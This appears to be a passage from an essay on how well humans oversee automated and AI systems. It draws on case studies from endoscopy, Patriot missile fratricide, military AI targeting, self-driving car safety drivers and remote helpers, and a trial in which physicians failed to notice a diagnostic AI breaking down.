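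Losing a skill and never acquiring it call for different remedies. A refresher course can help a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon, but not a programmer who has never understood the code. The problem of people never acquiring a skill also grows as experienced people retire, a worry Bainbridge had already raised about process plants.

### How much practice keeps a skill

Casner and colleagues conclude from the 1971 experiment that, as a rule of thumb, hand skills need only occasional practice once people have learned them thoroughly, whereas mental skills need regular practice however well people learned them. American rules partly reflect this. Pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. Even six months seems too long, since the pilots in the experiment had declined after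 four.

There is no comparable figure for work with AI. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The usual proposal is to have doctors work regularly with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, as does Siddique, and it resembles Bainbridge's idea of letting operators run the plant by hand for part of every shift. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI after it arrived, and detection fell in those colonoscopies.

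If the AI caused the Polish drop, turning the AI off now and then is probably not enough. Practice works best when people can see their mistakes, as a pilot who drifts off altitude can on the altimeter. An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma normally never finds out. A clinic could run the AI silently and show doctors afterwards what they had missed, although none of these studies tried it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying techniques that make doctors think for themselves before they rely on the AI.

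Researchers know even less about how quickly skill returns. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists did their last set of colonoscopies an average of about four months after the set with AI, and performed at roughly their starting level. But the researchers never tested them unaided during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. Old habits could plausibly return within days or weeks, while forgotten knowledge would take longer to relearn. Scientific American describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when it was taken away, and they could not have relearned those tasks during an emergency.

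### Why the cover weakens as reliance grows

An AI can be worth using even if people get worse at working without it. Suppose the detection rate rises by 8.1 percentage points when the AI is on, the average that Budzyń and colleagues quote from 20 randomised trials, and falls by 6.0 points when it is off, as in Poland. Doctors will then find adenomas in more patients overall if they use the AI in more than about 43 per cent of colonoscopies. The Polish team suspects that the trials overstate the benefit because exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors in the control groups. If those doctors had also lost 6.0 points, the threshold rises to about 74 per cent, which a busy clinic could still easily exceed.

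Human backup, however, is for cases where the AI is not working, and better average performance can hide a decline in those cases. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a person caught 24 per cent of failures when each of four conditions, including skill, held 70 per cent of the time. If the skill condition held 50 per cent of the time and the other three did not change, the person would catch 17 per cent.

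Heavier use makes such a drop more likely. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 endoscopists in the US veterans' health system. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80 per cent of screening and surveillance colonoscopies. They therefore get far less unaided practice than the Polish doctors did, which makes ordinary skill decay a more realistic worry. A quarter of them were concerned about relying on AI too much.

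The better the AI works, the longer a decline in doctors' unaided skill can go unnoticed, because the combined results stay good. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The Polish clinics could do this because their trial included set days without AI. A clinic that always leaves the AI on can't measure unaided performance, and may not learn how well its doctors work alone until the system fails.

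## Patriot batteries in 2003: operators who carried out the system's recommendation

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft on their own side. They destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Both times, the system had reported an incoming enemy missile. Unlike an endoscopist working with an AI, who can still see the bowel, a Patriot operator sits in a closed compartment on a truck and sees symbols drawn by a computer.

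### How the system classified targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar tracks an object, and a computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The computer bases the classification on how the object flies and whether it answers an *IFF* ("identification friend or foe") signal, as friendly aircraft do automatically.

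In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

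That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an engagement. The Army came home very confident in the system, and then cut its crews' training and experience. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode, so the general danger was foreseen, though probably not the particular ways in which it killed people.

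### A minute to decide about the Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

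The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado that did not answer the IFF signal met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some failures of this kind may not have shown up in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. So neither the airmen nor the Patriot operators knew that the IFF had failed.

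The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered recognising threats in general and gave little attention to false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been the best check available, but it is hard to do for people who believe a missile is about to hit them.

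*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF. The British board listed the IFF as one of eight contributory factors, most of which concerned how the Army had set up the battery and its rules. The British list seems more useful, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail and a battery should be able to cope when it does.

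### The order that fired at the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before anything was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that it could not shoot. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The officer either did not know this or forgot it, much as the captain of the USS John McCain did not know what his ship's manual mode would do. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F/A-18.

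The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre then ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of launch procedures, but gives no details. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

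These differences may never be settled, because the battalion's data recorders were not working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004). Riggs, a Dallas television journalist, had been embedded with the battalion before the shooting. If Hawley is right, the second look itself caused the launch, and nobody knowingly decided to fire.

### Permission to refuse, and reasons to

The operators were allowed to hold fire. To do that sensibly they needed some reason to think the symbol was wrong, and most of what might have supplied one was missing:

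| What could have contradicted the screen | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF reply | The aircraft's IFF had a fault |
| A reply in a second, unencrypted IFF mode | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired first |
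| The command centre's view of the F/A-18 | It showed a missile too |
| The speed of the supposed missile on 2 April | The launchers fired before anyone checked it |

The last two rows rest partly on Riggs's unnamed Army sources, who said that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The computer had calculated both points from the track that was in doubt, so they gave the operator no independent way to check it.

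The agreement between the batteries has a similar weakness. Central Command found that the matching reports made operators more and more confident. Suppose an officer thinks a track is equally likely to be a missile or an aircraft, and a second battery reports a missile nine times in ten when the track is a missile and once in ten when it is an aircraft. If the two batteries make their mistakes independently, a second report of a missile raises the odds to nine to one. But if the same error affects both batteries, the second would report a missile whether the track was a missile or an aircraft, and the odds would still be even. Central Command's summary did not explain what had fooled the operators, but two Patriot radars scanning the same sky could easily share an error.

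According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 of the pair change to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had a few more seconds, so they checked the flight data first and held fire. The data came from the same system as the symbol, but it included measurements such as speed, which can contradict the system's classification. The crew could use their authority because they had both the extra time and data to check.

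### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The crews also had no good estimate of how often the symbol was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But a system that mistook only one in 4,600 friendly flights for a missile would report about as many false missiles as real ones.

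Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Even 200 would mean that only about one missile symbol in 23 was real. A battery in Jordan had seen the problem before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

Crews clearly did not fire at hundreds of false tracks. In some cases, operators may have seen a symbol and not believed it. Other tracks may have vanished on their own or appeared where no launcher could respond, and Riggs gives no breakdown. As with airline crews, judging Patriot operators by the disasters alone probably makes them look worse than they were.

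The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended more control by operators. The Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That rule protects aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. There were no more ballistic missiles to engage after the restriction.

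The Army also changed its training, and trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still thought the training was too short and reported that similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, particularly when something unexpected happened. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

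### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of someone who did refuse. He was the Soviet officer on duty just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet Union was already on alert because its forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

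Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Neither belief depended on what the computer was showing him that night. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of confirmation meant little in the first minutes. He said he had been far from certain.

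The story is famous because of how it ended, and one rescue cannot show how often people in his position would get it right. His argument about the number of missiles would have misled him if an attack had begun with a small strike. He also could not launch anything himself. He was advising people who might have doubted the alarm too, so it is hard to know how much depended on him.

Riggs's sources described something similar on a small scale. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had fired at it. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and held fire. In both cases the whole picture was hard to believe. The track that led the battery to shoot down the F/A-18 showed a single missile on a plausible path, and Riggs's sources said it did not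 look like any false track the crew had seen before. People who know what an attack should look like may be good at rejecting absurd errors, but these cases are not much evidence that they can reject convincing ones.

### Twenty seconds per target

Later systems recommend people and buildings as targets, often long before anyone fires. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, which they described as an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the investigation, as quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why each person was on them. One anonymous source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. That well-known figure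 is his description of his own practice, not a measured average or an official rule.

Fortune (2024) reports that the magazines' sources put Lavender's accuracy at about 90 per cent. If that figure and the 20 seconds for the check are both right, the check would have caught very few of the errors. It would have stopped a strike on a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not on a man. More time would have helped only if the officer used it to look at the underlying intelligence. Officers would have been approving strikes on people as routinely as programmers come to approve an AI agent's commands.

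Israel's military, the IDF, denied the account in a response to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that the "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The first two statements contradict the magazines' account, but the third doesn't, because some officers could have skipped an examination that the directives required.

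*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It is a campaigning organisation rather than an official inquiry, and its finding doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a target.

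### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New York Times reported in March that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) account of the findings, the strike had relied on outdated targeting data. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation.

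AI's part in it is much less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the military used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder said that Maven had Anthropic's Claude model built in and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

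None of that establishes that Maven chose the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven did recommend the site, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the conclusion in its title on unnamed sources. Bloomberg also described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter that passed the story on, makes a much stronger claim than that in its headline. In October, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

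Both versions could be true. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the place was a military target. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the note was missed and the military's systems were not connected. If so, a person with full authority to reject the target and plenty of time to review it could still have approved it. The evidence against it was in a different system and in public satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance.

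Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI could well have detected the school by comparing the target with recent satellite images, but it would probably have approved the target too if it had checked it against the same old records.

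## Self-driving cars: safety drivers and remote helpers

Self-driving car companies have used two kinds of human backup. A *safety driver* sits behind the wheel of a test car, watches the road and takes over when necessary. A *remote helper* sits in an office, possibly on another continent, and answers questions from driverless cars that encounter something ambiguous. Safety drivers have to stay attentive when nothing is happening. Remote helpers don't, but each one serves many cars.

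### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs from the car's records how the system classified her:

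| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switches between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
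| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar picked up the woman early enough. But the software discarded her previous positions each time it changed her classification, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before it would brake. Uber had built in this pause so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to step in during the pause, but the system did not alert her that it had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car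 hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track with a dummy. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

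This failure was only partly unforeseen. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such crossings. The company had foreseen the hazard and relied on the driver to handle it. It seems to have missed that the software would discard the pedestrian's path whenever its label for the pedestrian changed.

### What the driver could have done

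The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car recorded her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision.

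The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The safety driver had the skill and the means to stop the car, but she didn't notice the pedestrian in time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That is fairly quick, but three seconds before the collision the software had still not identified any danger. Some drivers take much longer. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. People would presumably react faster in an emergency, but they would also have to work out what was wrong, which the pilots of Air France 447 failed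 to do even though alarms sounded from the start.

### Why it is hard to keep watching

The driver had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the system in control. On the night of the crash she had been on public roads for 39 minutes, longer than the half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge cited.

Research the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it rarely fails. Investigators have seen this kind of complacency in air traffic control, in simulated industrial plants and in the grounding of a passenger ship. The agency concludes that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency.

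The safety driver put her phone in the centre console before setting off, and the show was running for the whole trip, so her attention did not just drift. But automation also makes such a choice feel safe. On her first loop that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road where the crash happened later. In an ordinary car, she would very likely have run off the road, but in this one nothing happened. A driver who repeatedly gets away with looking down learns that she doesn't have to watch the road.

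Uber's arrangements did little to counter this. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people per car to one because a new tablet made it easier for the driver to log events. Cameras in the cars filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The driver had even received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures seem sensible, though they mean that the human backup also needs monitoring.

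### How a robotaxi asks for help

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, have nobody behind the wheel. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Its remote helpers do not watch the cars. They wait for a request, which goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, and sends a question.
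2. Software passes the question to a free helper who has qualified for that type of request.
3. The helper answers it or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show and follows or rejects it.
5. The helper goes back into the pool and may next get a car in a different city.

The car stays in control throughout and keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey, in one of seven company letters from early 2026, that the average time to an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the car usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of the letter they had never done so outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. The truck company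 Aurora allows no remote driving. If one of its trucks gets no answer, it carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is only a rough guide to their workload, because some cars are always parked or charging, and the workload depends on how often the others request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, and that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

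Remote assistance mostly removes the vigilance problem, because helpers are called only when there is something to look at. But the car has to detect that it needs help. The software in Tempe classified the pedestrian as a parked or passing vehicle and registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a helper who needs a few seconds could not have saved her. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions. It can help when the software detects that it can't resolve a situation and the car has time to wait, but not when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong interpretation.

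A helper can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, as the law requires. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a helper in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Markey's office reasonably sees the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars do not act on dangerous advice.

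### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. However, the cars sometimes ask a helper to confirm before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

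The cars handled the outage at first. Waymo's product director told the city's supervisors that by evening more and more cars were reaching dark traffic lights and requesting confirmation, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The helpers fell behind, and cars stood at intersections and in traffic lanes waiting for an answer. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

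KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for at least two minutes during the outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 *stoppages* of that length. Wang's figure is more plausible, since one car can stall several times and 1,500 cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet in all its cities. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals that day. If all the long stoppages happened at such intersections, roughly one in five crossings involved a wait of two minutes or more.

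The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that during some of those waits, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and in two cases the city's first responders did it. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. So the helpers' backup was overloaded too, and firefighters and police had to do work they had never agreed to do.

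The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the dark traffic lights, because the cars could evidently get past them. But what a car does while it waits is also a design decision. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard needs a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car can't continue. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* presents the blackout as an example of why. Stopping when in doubt works well for one car on a quiet street but poorly for hundreds of cars on the routes that fire engines need.

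### Why enough helpers can suddenly be too few

As an invented example of how quickly this can happen, suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers, each request takes a helper 30 seconds, and a car stands still until it gets an answer. Together, the helpers can handle 40 requests a minute.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| A moving car asks for help | every 40 minutes | every 10 minutes |
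| Requests per minute if nobody has to queue | about 20 | nearly 80 |
| Requests the helpers can handle per minute | 40 | 40 |
| Cars standing still at any moment | about 10 | about 400 |
| Time until a car gets its answer | about 30 seconds | about 10 minutes |

On an ordinary evening, the requests have unrelated causes, so they are spread out over time. The helpers are busy half the time, and by the standard queueing formula only about one request in 270 has to wait. A manager would probably think the team was too big.

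During the power cut, each car requests help four times as often, and the queue grows until half the fleet is waiting, even though no helper makes a mistake or works slowly. The queue stops growing at that point only because waiting cars can't send more requests. The 400 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, which is exactly as many as the helpers can handle.

Doubling the staff to 40 would cut the queueing time to seconds, but three-quarters of them would be idle on a normal evening. Halving the number of questions would cut it almost as much. Spreading helpers over several cities makes better use of them, as long as the cities don't all have trouble at once. That could happen if a faulty software update sent to every car raised the same question everywhere at the same time.

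Safety drivers do not have this weakness, because each car has its own. In a power cut, hundreds of them would have taken over at once, with hardly any queue. But hundreds of people would also have had to spend the rest of the year watching cars that drive well without them.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars requested human help. Software updates now give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had also changed how its operations team responds to outages, improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency. It would not disclose the ratio of helpers to cars or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic. In January it had told the state regulator only that cars obstructed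 emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The software change will probably help in the next power cut, because it removes the human check from a situation the company now understands. It will help much less when something else makes many cars request help at once. Staffing and the hotline matter more then, but outsiders can't judge the staffing without the numbers. From July 2026, a state law requires that emergency workers be able to reach a human operator on the hotline within 30 seconds.

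California's regulators have since become stricter over other problems. In November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after more recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

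The legal outcome of the Tempe crash fits this quite well. Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was the lowest-ranking participant and the only person convicted.

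The safety driver arguably deserved blame, since she was watching television instead of the road and would probably have had time to stop. She is a less sympathetic example than an operator blamed for something nobody could have prevented. The NTSB, which investigates causes and does not assign legal blame, named her inattention as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Her guilt does not remove the company's responsibility, because Uber had chosen to rely on a single person for emergency braking in a job where inattention was predictable, and it had a camera that would have shown the problem to anyone who checked the footage.

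The public can't easily blame remote helpers because it doesn't know who they are. After the power cut, the criticism went to Waymo, and its representative accepted "full responsibility" for the communication failures. Within the company, however, helpers who make a mistake immediately lose their certification and must retrain before they can assist another car, according to Waymo's letter to Markey.

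## Physicians and a diagnostic AI that broke down

A robotaxi can request help when its software detects a problem, but a diagnostic AI that starts to fail may keep giving answers in the same form as before. The physician then has to notice the change. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made an AI steadily worse without telling participants, to test how well they would notice.

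### Forty heart sounds

The trial had 48 participants. The researchers call them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, which mostly meant deciding whether there was a murmur. A screen showed the AI's recommendation and two visual displays of the sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests.

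In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were correct for 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was badly broken.

Participants' final answers were 81.5 per cent correct in the first block and 58.3 per cent correct in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. Their final answers therefore agreed with the AI about 42 per cent of the time in that block.

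Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway, because heart sounds are hard to interpret. But half the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, so their unassisted accuracy serves as a baseline. That accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than accuracy with the AI. So tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain the decline. The mismatched pictures don't easily explain it either, because they were on the screen for the unassisted answers too.

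After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 per cent) said they had noticed. The second figure may overstate how many did, because a direct question hints that there was something to notice.

Many participants evidently rejected wrong recommendations one at a time without concluding that the AI had broken down. A physician who does this may protect their own patient but has no reason to report the system, so it keeps giving wrong recommendations to others. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that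 about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily estimate the error rate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor these systems across many patients, which seems more promising than asking each physician to be more vigilant.

### Why judging first was supposed to help

Someone who reads "abnormal" before listening may listen for a murmur and find one. The usual remedy is *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes people think for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Committing to an answer first should lead a physician to treat the AI's recommendation as new evidence instead of a starting point. It also lets them see each time the AI disagrees with them, which should make a malfunction easier to detect.

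The researchers randomly assigned 24 participants to judge first and 24 to see the AI's recommendation first. They expected judging first to help people catch the AI's errors. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. The initial answers of those who judged first were more accurate than their final ones, and some of them changed correct answers to wrong ones.

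These results do not establish that judging first is harmful. The two groups changed differently over the four blocks ($p = 0.037$), but their overall accuracy was about the same. The gap in the last block was 1.25 sounds per person, and a rough test using the published averages and spreads gives a $p$ of about 0.09. The same figures suggest that any benefit from judging first would be very small.

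An accurate AI gives similar results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85 per cent when the AI went first, 82 per cent when they went first, and 75 per cent using conventional resources. The difference between the first two scores could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, which is not very surprising because following good advice usually helps.

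In their trial, physicians who went first gave their diagnoses to the AI, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Judging first may therefore protect physicians from the AI's influence but expose the AI to theirs.

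The best result for people who made their own decision before seeing the AI's comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 doctors to choose drug doses for patients with sepsis and then showed them an AI's recommendation. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent if requests for senior help are included.

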